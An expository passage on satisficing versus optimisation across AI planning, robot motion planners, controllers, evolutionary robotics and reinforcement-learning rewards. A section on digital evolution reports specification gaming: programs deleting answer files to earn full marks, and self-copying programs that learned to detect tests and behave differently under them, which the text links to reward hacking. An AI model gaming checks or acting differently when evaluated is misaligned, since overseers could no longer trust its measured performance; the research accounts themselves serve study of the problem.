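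More recent designers have applied the same thinking to soft materials. Tripaldi's *In Praise Of Useless Robots* describes an artificial octopus arm, made by the roboticist Cecilia Laschi and her colleagues, whose movements emerge partly from how its material responds to outside forces.

### Finding a plan and finding the best plan

AI researchers who kept working on planners also had to decide how good a plan should be. In their survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, first published in 1999, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) contrast traditional planning, which looks for actions that reach a goal, with planning that maximises expected utility. Their example is an office robot that fetches coffee and mail. Its owner could ask for a guarantee that the coffee arrives, the highest score on a list of tasks, or a sufficient chance of success with almost no chance of disaster. The last of these is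 a satisficing standard.

Finding a good enough plan can take far less computation than finding the best one. Suppose a robot has to rearrange 1,000 blocks from one set of stacks into another. It can put every block on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most 2,000 moves. A computer can write out this plan almost instantly. If the robot leaves in place any blocks that are already stacked correctly from the table up, the plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one, because every other block has to move at least once. But Gupta and Nau proved in 1992 that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on every problem as the number of blocks grows.

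The International Planning Competition, where researchers test their programs on the same problems, has separate optimal and satisficing tracks. In the optimal track, a program gets a point only for a plan with the lowest possible cost. In the satisficing track, any valid plan counts, but its score is the cost of the best plan known to the judges divided by its own cost. A plan that costs 60 when the best known costs 50 therefore scores 0.83. Programs have 30 minutes, and successful ones such as LAMA, which won in 2008 and 2011, find a first plan quickly and then use the remaining time to look for better ones. The "agile" track, added in 2014, is closer to Simon's idea of a satisficer, which would stop at the first plan, because it rewards only the speed of finding a plan within five minutes.

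The 2023 competition kept all three tracks. Ragnarok, which divides its time among several search programs, won the optimal track, and other programs won the other two. Large language models can now compete with planners, at least at finding a plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave three of them problems from the competition's learning track, and GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. All three models did worse when the researchers replaced meaningful names with arbitrary ones. The researchers counted solved problems, so they did not test whether a language model can find an optimal plan or prove that a plan is optimal.

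Malte Helmert and Gabriele Röger showed in *How Good is Almost Perfect?* (2008) that the gap between the two tasks often remains even as planners get better at estimating how far they are from the goal. They studied A*, a standard method for finding lowest-cost plans. A* adds the cost of each partial plan to an estimate of the remaining cost, which must never be too high. Before it can confirm that a plan has the lowest cost, it has to examine every situation where this total is lower than the plan's cost.

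A robot might have to switch on 20 lamps from a panel, one per step, using a planner whose estimate of the remaining steps is always one too low until the job is finished. Every unfinished combination of lamps then appears to belong to a 19-step plan, although the shortest plan takes 20 steps. A* has to examine and rule out all 2²⁰ − 1 of these combinations, just over a million. With 40 lamps, it has to examine about a trillion. A satisficing planner that always moves to the combination with the lowest estimate examines 20 in the first case and 40 in the second.

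A person can see that the order of the lamps does not matter, and researchers have since written planners that detect many such symmetries. But Helmert and Röger proved that the same growth occurs in several of the competition's standard problems, including one where a robot carries balls between two rooms. In those problems, a better estimate does not prevent this growth unless it is perfect, and the planner spends most of its time proving that no better plan exists.

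### Robot motion planners

A robot arm that reaches into a cupboard faces a similar problem with continuous movements. An arm with seven joints has seven angles to set at every moment, and computing the exact set of collision-free positions is impractical. Chee Yap notes in the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Robotics Challenges and Vision* (2013) that exact planners had been limited to simple robots with three variables to set, and that methods based on random sampling had dominated practice since the mid-1990s.

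The rapidly exploring random tree, or RRT, is one of these methods. It starts a tree at the arm's current position and repeatedly picks a random position. Each time, it finds the nearest position already in the tree and adds a short movement from there towards the random one, if nothing is in the way. When a branch reaches the goal, the planner has a path. If a path with some room around it exists, the chance of finding one approaches certainty as the planner takes more samples.

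Sertac Karaman and Emilio Frazzoli proved in 2011 that, under mild conditions, the probability that RRT's path converges to the shortest is zero, however long the planner runs. Each new position stays attached to the position it was first connected to, so an early detour remains part of every path that grows from it. Their alternative, RRT*, compares several nearby positions before attaching a new one and reconnects older positions when the new one offers a shorter route. Its path converges to the shortest as the number of samples grows without limit, and each sample takes only a constant factor more computation than in RRT. But a robot has to move after a limited number of samples, so many engineers accept the first path and smooth out its corners, although smoothing will not usually move a path to the other side of an obstacle.

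If no path exists, a planner that samples at random keeps running until it reaches a time limit, even if the planner is an optimal one. Yap proposed planners with a tolerance ε that always finish. They must return a path if there is one with a clearance of at least Kε, for some fixed K greater than 1, and must report "No Path" if none has a clearance of ε/K. Between these limits, either answer is acceptable. Yap argued that this was good enough for robotics because sensors and motors are never exact, so a robot could not safely use a path with almost no clearance.

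### Is satisficing just optimisation with search costs?

A defender of optimisation can accept all these results and reply that the engineers were simply taking into account the time and resources that computation uses. The British statistician I. J. Good called this type II rationality in 1971, and *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* quotes his definition, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

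Suppose a robot takes 2 seconds to work out each possible route, and the travel times are equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150 seconds. If its best route so far takes r seconds, computing one more will save (r − 50)²/200 seconds of travel on average. This equals the 2 seconds it takes to compute the route when r is 70. The robot should therefore satisfice with an aspiration level of 70 seconds, taking the first route that is at least that fast, because no other rule gives a lower average total time. It will compute five routes on average, which takes 10 seconds, and the journey will then average 60 seconds.

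In a larger building where routes take from 100 to 200 seconds, the right level is 120, and a robot that accepts only routes of 70 seconds or less will never leave. If a robot moves from the larger building to the smaller one and keeps its level of 120, its average total time will be about 88 seconds instead of 70. Satisficing is optimal only if someone knows the range of travel times. A robot that does not know the range could estimate it by computing some routes, but it would then have to decide how many to compute, which is another search problem.

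A satisficer usually relaxes its level after repeated failures. If the robot starts at 70 seconds and adds 10 after every five failures, it will eventually leave either building. In the larger one, it will waste 40 seconds before its level rises above the time the fastest possible route takes. This isn't optimal, but the robot can do it without knowing which building it is in.

Hansson and Mayer (2013), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, a paper that dates from 1988, argue that the quality of a solution depends partly on the time and effort needed to find it. They compare planning to a general choosing between two colonels, one who needs three days to write a brilliant plan and another who can produce a riskier one in three hours. If time is short, the general should choose the second.

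Because this fuller measure includes the work of planning, a planner that tries to prove its solution is the best guarantees that it isn't. The planner has to work out at least the steps on its chosen path, but to prove that no better path exists, it also has to examine steps off that path. Finding the same path without examining those extra steps would have taken less work and so would have been a better solution.

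Only a planner that guessed right at every step could have found the path without the extra work, so the argument compares a real method with a lucky one. Hansson and Mayer concluded that planners should give up guarantees and maximise expected utility instead. This is still optimisation, but it requires probabilities for outcomes that the planner has not yet examined. Someone also has to supply the utilities, which can change the choice. In the paper, one user prefers a certain 55-move solution to an even chance of 10 or 90 moves, while another prefers the gamble.

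Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided the comparison with luck by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. Let M be a machine, E the environment it works in, and V(l, M, E) the expected performance of program l when M runs it in E. A program l* is bounded-optimal if

V(l*, M, E) ≥ V(l, M, E) for every program l that M can run.

Time spent deciding, including time spent deciding how long to decide, lowers V like any other delay. This matters because, as *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* points out, choosing the best computation is often harder than the original decision. A machine can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one always meets the definition of bounded optimality. But the designer, rather than the machine, has to find that program, and needs to know E well enough to calculate or measure V.

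Russell and Subramanian also offered a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on large problems, it would do as well as the best program when run on a machine faster by some constant factor. This can help when the deadline is unknown. The robot can run its planner for 1 second, then start again with 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, keeping the latest finished plan. If the deadline comes after the first second, the latest finished run will have had more than a quarter of the elapsed time. On a machine four times as fast, the robot would therefore do at least as well as one that had known the deadline from the start.

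The objection is therefore right when designers can measure the costs and know the environment. If they can't, they can still say afterwards that some set of costs would have made the robot's choice optimal, but that doesn't help them build the robot.

### Satisficing controllers

Wynn Stirling and Michael Goodrich at Brigham Young University built satisficing into the controller. The controller may take any action whose benefit is at least b times its cost, as in Goodrich's example of the driver behind a slow car.

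We can see what this permits with the trolley from the account of Kalman's regulator, which moves at speed u = −kx when it is x metres from its mark. With equal weights on distance and speed, the best gain k is 1, and the lowest possible cost of finishing from x is x². Let the benefit of moving be the rate at which x² falls, which is 2kx². The cost is the rate at which the trolley runs up its bill, (1 + k²)x². The trolley may therefore use any gain for which

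2k ≥ b(1 + k²).

Only the optimal gain of 1 qualifies if b = 1, but any gain from 0.5 to 2 qualifies if b = 0.8, and the total cost is then at most 25 per cent above the minimum. A designer concerned about slow sensors can choose 0.5, which doubles the delay the trolley can tolerate from 1.57 to 3.14 seconds. Every permitted gain also brings the trolley to its mark, because x² keeps falling while the benefit is positive.

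Curtis and Beard (2004) extended the idea to machines that Kalman's linear equations do not describe. Computing the lowest possible cost from every state is usually infeasible for these machines. The method needs only a measure of distance from the goal that the controls can always reduce, though finding one can be difficult. Curtis and Beard also identified a group of satisficing controllers with margins like those of Kalman's regulator. Each is optimal for some cost function, but the designer does not have to choose that function first.

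### The treasure hunt

Engineers have rarely tested satisficing and optimising robots on the same task. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) did so in *Heuristic Satisficing Inferential Decision Making in Human and Robot Active Perception*, using a treasure hunt in which a searcher moves among obstacles, finds objects and inspects their features to decide which are treasures. People searched in a virtual-reality room at Duke University, and simulated robots searched the same layouts.

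In one version, each inspection used part of a limited budget. The robots chose their route and inspections by maximising information gained minus weighted penalties for distance and inspections. They beat the people in all six case studies on every measure, including information gained per metre and per inspection. Chen and colleagues were not surprised, because a budget is easy to write into a mathematical model.

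In another version, fog hid most of the room. The optimising robots often had no object in view to plan for, and they classified few objects. People followed walls, swept rooms systematically or wandered at random, and went straight for anything they saw. The researchers turned these habits into a program called AdaptiveSwitch. If it finds nothing after a set number of steps, it chooses a method of exploring again, with its current one made less likely. It classified slightly more objects than the people did and travelled a shorter distance.

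The team then put a small wheeled robot in a ten-by-six-foot box of real fog. AdaptiveSwitch found every object in all three layouts. In the first layout, it travelled 6.4 metres on average. A simpler rule that mostly drove forwards also found everything, but averaged 8.4 metres. The researchers did not run the two optimising planners in the box, so the evidence against them comes from simulation. Both planners worked from what the robot could see. A planner that assigned a value to exploring unseen areas might have done better, though fog also makes it hard for a robot to tell where it is.

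The researchers studied time pressure separately, as a classification task with no movement. They used three rules based on people's behaviour to classify 500 records of cars, each with six features. With three-quarters of the full time, all three rules were more accurate than a rival program labelled "Bayes optimal", and used fewer features. But that program was a naive Bayes classifier, which is optimal only if the features are independent of one another within each class, and they may not have been. When features overlap, the classifier counts the same evidence more than once, so using all six can make it less accurate.

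Chen and colleagues recommend keeping both kinds of method on a robot and using the optimiser when its model is good. The robot then needs a way to tell when the model is no longer good, such as the failure detection that Gat wanted in every control loop.

Robot makers have returned to layers. In February 2025 the American company Figure announced Helix, a controller for its humanoid robots. One neural network interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second, and a smaller one moves the upper body 200 times a second without waiting for the first. In January 2026 the company added a layer for balance and whole-body movement that runs 1,000 times a second. The layers are divided by speed, much like the designs Gat described, but Figure trained these networks by optimisation, whereas Brooks wired his modules by hand.

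## Robots designed by artificial evolution, from the 1990s

Rodney Brooks wired the layers of his robots by hand, and each new layer could interfere with any earlier one. Three layers form 3 pairs that might interfere, and ten layers form 45, not counting effects that pass through the robot's surroundings. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands, at the University of Sussex, argued in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics* (1993) that engineers would soon be unable to foresee all these interactions. They proposed evolving robot controllers instead, with a modified genetic algorithm.

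### "Where shall we go to from here?"

Most engineers used genetic algorithms to find the best values for a fixed set of variables. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1993), in *Genetic Convergence in a Species of Evolved Robot Control Architectures*, argued that evolution works differently. An optimiser's objective scores every possible design from the start, so it makes sense to ask "what is best?" But no single measure of fitness covers apes, jellyfish and bacteria, and an evolving population explores only designs close to its current ones. Harvey and colleagues thought the better question was "where shall we go to from here?" They cited De Jong's similar argument about the genetic algorithm.

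Engineers can specify a robot's first task exactly but cannot list every task they will want later. A controller that does more usually needs a longer genetic description, so the set of possible controllers has no fixed size. Because a sudden large increase in length would probably ruin a working controller, descriptions can only grow gradually. Harvey and colleagues therefore proposed that engineers evolve the current population to handle each new task as well, instead of starting again with random controllers. Brooks did something similar by hand when he debugged one layer before adding the next.

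The members of such a population are nearly identical. Users of genetic algorithms generally took this as a sign that the search was over, since crossing two similar parents produces little new. Harvey and colleagues relied on mutation to continue the search. A controller described by 33 binary digits has 561 variants that differ from it in one or two digits, while one described by 330 digits has 54,615. If mutation can reach all these variants, the population is stuck only when they are all worse. Harvey and colleagues thought this very unlikely for long descriptions, provided that similar descriptions usually have similar fitness.

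### Finding the middle of a room

They tested the method on a simulated round robot with two driven wheels, bumpers, whiskers and two light sensors. Each genetic description specified a neural network and the angles of the light sensors. The robot started near the wall of a round room with black walls and a white floor and ceiling. At every step it earned

G = exp(−d²/c),

where d was its distance from the centre and c was a constant that made G almost zero near the walls. If c were a fifth of the radius squared, for example, the robot would earn 1 at the centre, 0.29 halfway out and 0.007 at the wall. The total was highest for a robot that reached the centre quickly and stayed there.

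Each of the 60 controllers in the population had eight trials, with random noise in its network and in the simulated physics. The researchers counted only its worst score. Suppose one controller scores 250 in seven trials and 20 in the eighth, while another scores 180 every time. The second ranks higher under this rule, even though the first has a higher average of 221. Like the designers of H-infinity controllers, the researchers gave up some average performance for protection against bad cases.

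After about 20 generations the controllers were roughly 95 per cent alike, and their scores were still low. Scores rose sharply around generation 30, then gradually until the researchers stopped the run after about 77 generations. A successful robot used its two light sensors to drive fairly directly to the centre and circle there, although vision was not part of the scoring rule. The run showed that a population can improve greatly after its members have become nearly identical.

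The researchers had not yet tried a second task, so the experiment did not test their main proposal. They had also written the scoring rule themselves, and for this one task the population was evolving towards a fixed objective, as in ordinary optimisation. Their argument applies to a long series of tasks, and people would still have to choose those tasks and decide how to score them.

### Creatures that fell over

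In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, along with their controllers. Many eventually walked or swam convincingly. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that Sims scored creatures on land by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or snake-like movements. At first, the creatures instead evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some added a somersault.

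A tower could score well by falling over. When a rigid tower of height h topples around its base, its centre moves sideways by about h/2. Over ten seconds that is an average speed of h/20, so a taller tower always scores higher. A creature with clumsy early legs would have to move faster than the falling tower to survive. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature fall and settle before he started measuring.

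Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping creatures. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of them jumped, but a few were tall towers. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times higher than before, and Krcah discovered the trick only when he watched them.

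Evolved computer programs did similar things. One program was supposed to sort lists of numbers and was scored on whether its output was in order. It returned an empty list, which contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, programs were scored on how closely their output matched the correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring software then gave it and all its competitors full marks.

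Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying themselves in response. After he made the inputs random, programs evolved that used their faster methods only some of the time, so some passed the test. Ofria finally succeeded by comparing each program with its ancestors while it was running normally.

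Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 that researchers had sent in, so the collection cannot show how often such things happen. They do say that a mismatch between the intended goal and the score is probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises researchers. (Researchers who train neural networks now call this reward hacking.)

Satisficing does not remove the problem. Doncieux, Mouret and Bredeche (2009), in *Exploring New Horizons in Evolutionary Design of Robots*, point out that a robot scored only on avoiding collisions does best by standing still. A robot that stands still would also meet a requirement of no more than one collision an hour. But satisficing might have avoided Krcah's pole creatures, because his first experiment had already produced creatures that really jumped about 7 centimetres, and someone who needed only 5 could have stopped there.

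### When the simulator is wrong

Some of Sims's swimming creatures moved at impossible speeds by twitching small parts of their bodies, because his simulator made errors when parts moved quickly. Robert Feldt ran into a similar problem in 1997, when he evolved a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier and wanted to keep the force on the aircraft low. The evolved controllers produced forces too large for the computer to store. It recorded these forces as zero, so the controllers received perfect scores.

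Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real performance the reality gap. The designer wants a robot that works well in reality, but the program maximises performance in the simulator, which equals real performance plus an error. Suppose 1,000 designs would all walk at 1 metre a second in reality, and the simulator's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres a second. On average, the highest-scoring design would appear to walk at about 1.32 metres a second. With only ten designs, the average would be about 1.15. A larger search therefore tends to overstate the winner's real speed by more, and evolution makes this worse by breeding from designs that benefit from the errors.

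In their Golem project, published in 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack used simulation to evolve robots made of bars and motors. They scored the robots by how far they moved and made three of them with a 3D printer. The slowest of the three in simulation performed best in reality. It moved about 38 centimetres in simulation, and its printed version moved almost the same distance after allowing for its smaller size. The fastest moved 85 centimetres in simulation but only about 23 in reality, because its limbs slipped on the floor.

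In *Evolutionary Robotics and SAGA*, Harvey (1992) compared robot simulators to home-computer flight simulators, which are useful for practice but not enough training for carrying passengers. Testing every candidate on a real robot avoids the gap between simulation and reality but takes a long time. The Sussex experiment needed about 37,000 trials, which would take almost 26 days of continuous testing if each lasted a minute. According to Doncieux and colleagues, researchers who evolved controllers on real robots usually used populations of fewer than 30.

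Nick Jakobi, also at Sussex, proposed "minimal simulations", in which the designer models only the features of the world that the simulator can reproduce accurately and adds random noise so that evolution cannot rely on the rest. Engineers now do much the same when they train walking robots in simulation. Other researchers use data from the real robot to correct the simulator. Both approaches still optimise a simulated score, but they are meant to make that score a better guide to the real robot's performance.

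### Searching for novelty

A score can also mislead even when the simulator is perfect and the goal is exactly right. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley of the University of Central Florida evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. They scored each robot by its straight-line distance from the exit at the end of its run. Researchers call such a score deceptive because it can rank a robot in a dead end just behind the exit above one halfway along the correct route, which may first lead away from the exit.

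Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tried ignoring the exit. Their method, novelty search, works as follows.

1. Run each robot and record its behaviour, which in the maze was only the place where it finished.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours among the current population and an archive of earlier robots. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15.
3. Calculate the robot's novelty, ρ(x) = (1/k)[dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)], where x is its behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are the similar ones, and dist is a measure of the difference between two behaviours.
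4. Add the robot to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
5. Breed from the robots with the highest novelty and repeat.

In the maze, dist was the squared distance between two finishing places. Suppose k = 3 and a robot stops in a dead end where the three nearest earlier robots finished 1, 2 and 2 units away. Its novelty is (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. Another robot that stops 10, 12 and 20 units from the three nearest earlier ones has a novelty of about 215, even if it is further from the exit. As more robots finish in the dead end, the novelty of finishing there falls.

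The researchers ended a run once a robot finished within five units of the exit. The table gives the number of successful runs. In the "random" runs, the program gave each robot a random score.

| Maze | Distance to exit | Novelty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

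In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robot trials on average, compared with 56,000 for the search that used distance. Lehman and Stanley also evolved two-legged walkers, which they compared by their position at each second. Over 15 simulated seconds, the best walker from each novelty run travelled 4.0 metres on average, against 2.9 metres when the score was distance travelled.

The hard maze shows the limits of Harvey's argument that long genetic descriptions offer many ways to escape a dead end. A description can have thousands of close variants, but they don't help if none of them scores higher than the current design.

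Novelty search still optimises at each step, because it favours the most novel robots, although what counts as novel changes as the archive grows. The exit matters only in the test that ends the run. This test is a satisficing rule, since any robot within five units of the exit is good enough. Lehman and Stanley note that this leaves no pressure to improve a solution after finding it, and suggest using an ordinary objective to do so.

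### Objections to novelty

The mazes suited novelty search because the researchers had built them to be deceptive. A score based on the length of corridor left between a robot and the exit would have risen with every step along the correct route, but only someone who already knew the route could have devised such a score, much as in Toffoli's example of the camera.

Other researchers have found a similar pattern in harder mazes, though novelty search fails more often there than in easier ones. In the most difficult maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), search by objective failed in all 100 runs and novelty search succeeded in 48. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), search by objective failed in every run on the hardest map, while novelty search solved it in 14 of 50.

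Someone also has to choose how to measure novelty. Lehman and Stanley tried defining a robot's behaviour as its distance from the exit, so that robots at the same distance counted as identical even if they were on opposite sides of the maze. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Recording 200 positions along each robot's path, instead of only the last, made little difference to how well the search did.

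Selecting for novelty is also difficult when the space of possible behaviours is large. When two outer walls of a maze were removed, a robot could always do something new by driving to a different spot outside, which did not help it learn to get through the maze. In *When Novelty Is Not Enough* (2011), Cuccu and Gomez used a task with far more possible solutions than earlier studies and found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for fitness. They also examined how novelty could improve an ordinary search by keeping the population varied, and their results support combining novelty with fitness.

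### Keeping thousands of good designs

An evolutionary program can combine variety with performance by keeping the best design it finds for each kind of behaviour. The designer divides the possible behaviours into cells, such as different ways of using six legs. The program randomly alters a design it already has and tests the result. If the new design's cell is empty or contains a worse design, the program stores the new one there. Designs compete only with others that behave similarly, so a slow but unusual gait can survive and may later lead to a fast one.

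*Quality Diversity* (2016), which gives these methods their usual name, argues that evolution is above all good at producing variety and optimises only within each niche. It rejects both the idea that evolution is an optimiser and Herbert Simon's view that it is a satisficer.

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues used such a collection to help a damaged robot walk. The robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers described each gait. They sorted gaits into cells by the share of time each leg spent on the ground, rounded to one of five values, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, possible cells. After simulating millions of gaits, the program had filled about 13,000 cells, each with the fastest gait it had found for that cell.

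When the real robot slows down, it picks a promising gait from the collection, tries it and measures its speed, without working out what has broken. If the gait is slower than predicted, the robot lowers its predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a leg no longer works, the robot soon rules out most gaits that rely on it and tries a different kind.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait after the search (m/s) |
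|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The speeds for the new gaits are medians. With one or more damaged legs, the robot typically needed about eight attempts and 66 seconds to find a new gait. The hand-designed gait is easy to beat here, because its designers had assumed six working legs. A standard search that began without the collection and had to adjust all 36 numbers is a more informative comparison, and it found no gait that worked.

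The robot stops searching when a gait's measured speed is more than 90 per cent of the best speed it predicts for any gait. If its best prediction is 0.30 metres a second, it accepts any gait faster than 0.27. Failed attempts lower the predictions and so can lower the required speed, much as Simon expected people to lower their aspirations after an unsuccessful search. The researchers had optimised thousands of gaits in advance so that the damaged robot could satisfice among them.

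They also had to choose how to describe a gait, but the choice mattered little in this case. The results were similar when they picked six descriptions at random from a list of 63. According to *Quality Diversity*, a poor choice on harder problems can prevent the search from finding the best designs.

### Automatic design in the 2020s

Doncieux and colleagues wrote in 2009 that most evolved robots could not yet match those designed by people. One reason was that the search was slow, since a new body is hard to judge until a controller has been trained to use it. Le Goff and Smith (2024), in *Efficient and Diverse Generative Robot Designs using Evolution and Intrinsic Motivation*, avoided most of this training with a controller that starts exploring within seconds. They divided a simulated arena into 64 squares and scored each body by the share of squares it visited in 20 minutes. They then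 trained a few of the resulting bodies for other tasks, such as climbing a hill and pushing a cube. These bodies did better than ones evolved with a fixed controller, but that controller had random settings, which made it a weak baseline.

Other researchers have calculated which changes would improve a design instead of relying on random mutation. In *Efficient Automatic Design of Robots* (2023), David Matthews, Sam Kriegman and colleagues used a simulator that calculates how a small change to any part of the body would affect the distance travelled. The program then changes all the parts at once in the direction that helps most. Starting from a random block with no legs, it produced a walking design in under half a minute on an ordinary computer. The team cast the design in soft silicone, and it walked when they pumped air in and out of it. This method follows the objective even more closely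 than evolution does, and it can stop at a design that no small change would improve, even if better designs exist.

People can now describe part of the goal in words. Text2Robot, which researchers at Duke University presented in 2025, turns a written request, such as one for a frog-like robot, into a three-dimensional shape, adds joints and motors, and evolves the body while training a controller to make it walk. The team printed and assembled working four-legged robots from these designs. In *LASeR* (2025), Song and colleagues had a language model propose changes to simulated soft robots, and prompted it to suggest something different when its designs became too similar. The words affect which designs these programs try, but the programs still select designs by a numerical score for walking or another task.

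The physical robots are usually simple. Yu and colleagues (2025), at Northwestern University, made leg-like modules that each have their own motor, battery and computer, and searched in simulation for good ways to join them. The assembled machines ran over rough ground outdoors and kept moving after serious damage. But engineers still design the bodies of companies' humanoid robots, including Figure's.

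At MIT, Kim, Wang and Rus (2025) used a type of AI model that generates images to propose shapes for a jumping robot's links, and simulated 500 designs at a time to see which jumped highest. The chosen robot jumped about 60 centimetres, 41 per cent higher than one the team had designed themselves. Very thin links might have done even better in simulation, but they would have broken when made in printed plastic. Because jump height does not measure how well a robot lands, the researchers ran a separate search for a better foot, which reduced falls by 84 per cent.

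## Reward as the design goal: learning machines, from the 2010s

An evolutionary program compares whole designs by their final scores. Reinforcement learning improves a single machine a little at a time. The machine, which researchers call the agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward. A training program then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. It aims to raise the expected value of the return,

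G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and so on. The designer sets γ, the discount factor, between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

Reinforcement learning is decades old, but it became a general engineering tool in the 2010s, when researchers combined it with large neural networks. In 2013 a team at DeepMind, then a small London company, trained networks to play seven Atari video games from screen images, using changes in the game's score as the reward. A delivery robot or a car has no built-in score, so its designer has to write the reward. The designer of a learning robot sets the priorities between its goals through this single number, rather than through wiring as Rodney Brooks did.

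### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of the field, claimed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) quotes this claim, which is known as the "reward hypothesis".

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the bolder proposal, in a paper called "Reward is enough", that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. A squirrel that only minimises its hunger, for example, still has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels. Sutton's earlier hypothesis was about what a reward can express, not what an agent would have to learn to earn it, so either claim could be true without the other.

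Games gave the 2021 claim its best support. DeepMind's AlphaZero had reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, rewarded only for each game's result. Language models, however, acquire most of their knowledge by predicting text before anyone applies a reward. This removes one reason for engineers to rely on reward, but it doesn't refute the claim, which is that reward could be sufficient.

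### Goals that one number cannot express

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* specifies what a designer's preferences must be like for Sutton's hypothesis to hold, without confirming or rejecting it. Among other things, the designer must be able to compare any two outcomes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function therefore excludes goals that are incomparable or incommensurable.

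The hospital choosing between delivery robots might have such goals. Suppose its managers cannot rank robot A, which is safer, against robot B, which is faster. They might still be unable to rank them if A made one more delivery a day. In that case the two were not exactly tied, because the extra delivery would have broken a tie. Any reward gives each robot a number, so one must score higher or both must score the same.

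Or suppose the managers believe that no number of deliveries could justify any increase in the risk of killing someone. A designer might set a reward of 1 for a delivery and −1,000,000 for a death. The best policy under this reward accepts any risk below one in a million for one more delivery. A larger penalty lowers the risk the policy accepts but never brings it to zero.

David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that some simple tasks also have no suitable reward if each reward depends only on the agent's current situation and action. For example, a robot might pass two junctions and have to turn the same way at both, left or right. It earns a₁ for turning left at the first junction and b₁ for turning right, and a₂ and b₂ at the second. The two acceptable routes earn a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ between them, and so do the two unacceptable routes, left then right and right then left. So some unacceptable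 route must score at least as high as an acceptable one. The designer can solve this by recording the first turn as part of the robot's situation, but has to realise that the record is necessary.

Silver and his co-authors had anticipated some of these objections. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes their statement that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. It disputes their view that methods with several separate objectives are solutions to special cases, and argues against using a single number. According to the textbook-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. If a goal is by definition something with consistent trade-offs, the hypothesis is close to a theorem. Most engineers first run into the more ordinary difficulty of not knowing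 what the weights should be.

### A walking robot's reward

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how engineers trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, by running 4,096 simulated copies at once for less than 20 minutes. The reward was a weighted sum of nine terms. The main ones encouraged the robot to move at the commanded speed and not in other directions. Others penalised collisions, effort and abrupt movements, and one rewarded longer steps because they looked better.

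The robot always learned to trot, but it often dragged a leg or held its body too high or too low. The engineers changed the reward weights until the gait was acceptable. When they trained Cassie, a two-legged robot, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot to get it to walk.

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), Kim, Oh and colleagues report that engineers often use ten or more reward terms and often spend several months tuning the weights. The team reduced the reward for Raibo, another four-legged robot, to three terms, all penalties.

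| Term | What the robot loses reward for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Command tracking | Squared error in speed and in turning rate | 10 |
| Joint torque | Sum of the squared torques of its motors | 0.005 |
| Smoothness | Squared changes in the joint positions it aims for | 0.06 |

The weights determine how much each term in the reward counts relative to the others. An error of 0.1 metres a second reduces the reward by 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. A rise of 20 in the robot's total squared torque reduces it by the same amount, and that is roughly what happens when one motor pushes with 11 newton-metres instead of 10. Few engineers could say in advance whether these two penalties should be equal. Kim and colleagues found Raibo's torque weight by trial and error.

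They replaced the other usual terms with 11 constraints. The table gives six of them, with the values that Raibo reached in simulation.

| Constraint | Limit | Raibo |
|---|---|---|
| Joints outside their permitted angles | At most 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Contact with anything but the feet | At most 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Feet out of step with the planned gait | At most 25% | 16% |
| Sliding speed at points of contact | At most 0.2 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
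| Height of a foot in mid-swing | At least 7 cm | 11 cm |
| Average height of the highest foot | At most 11 cm | 9 cm |

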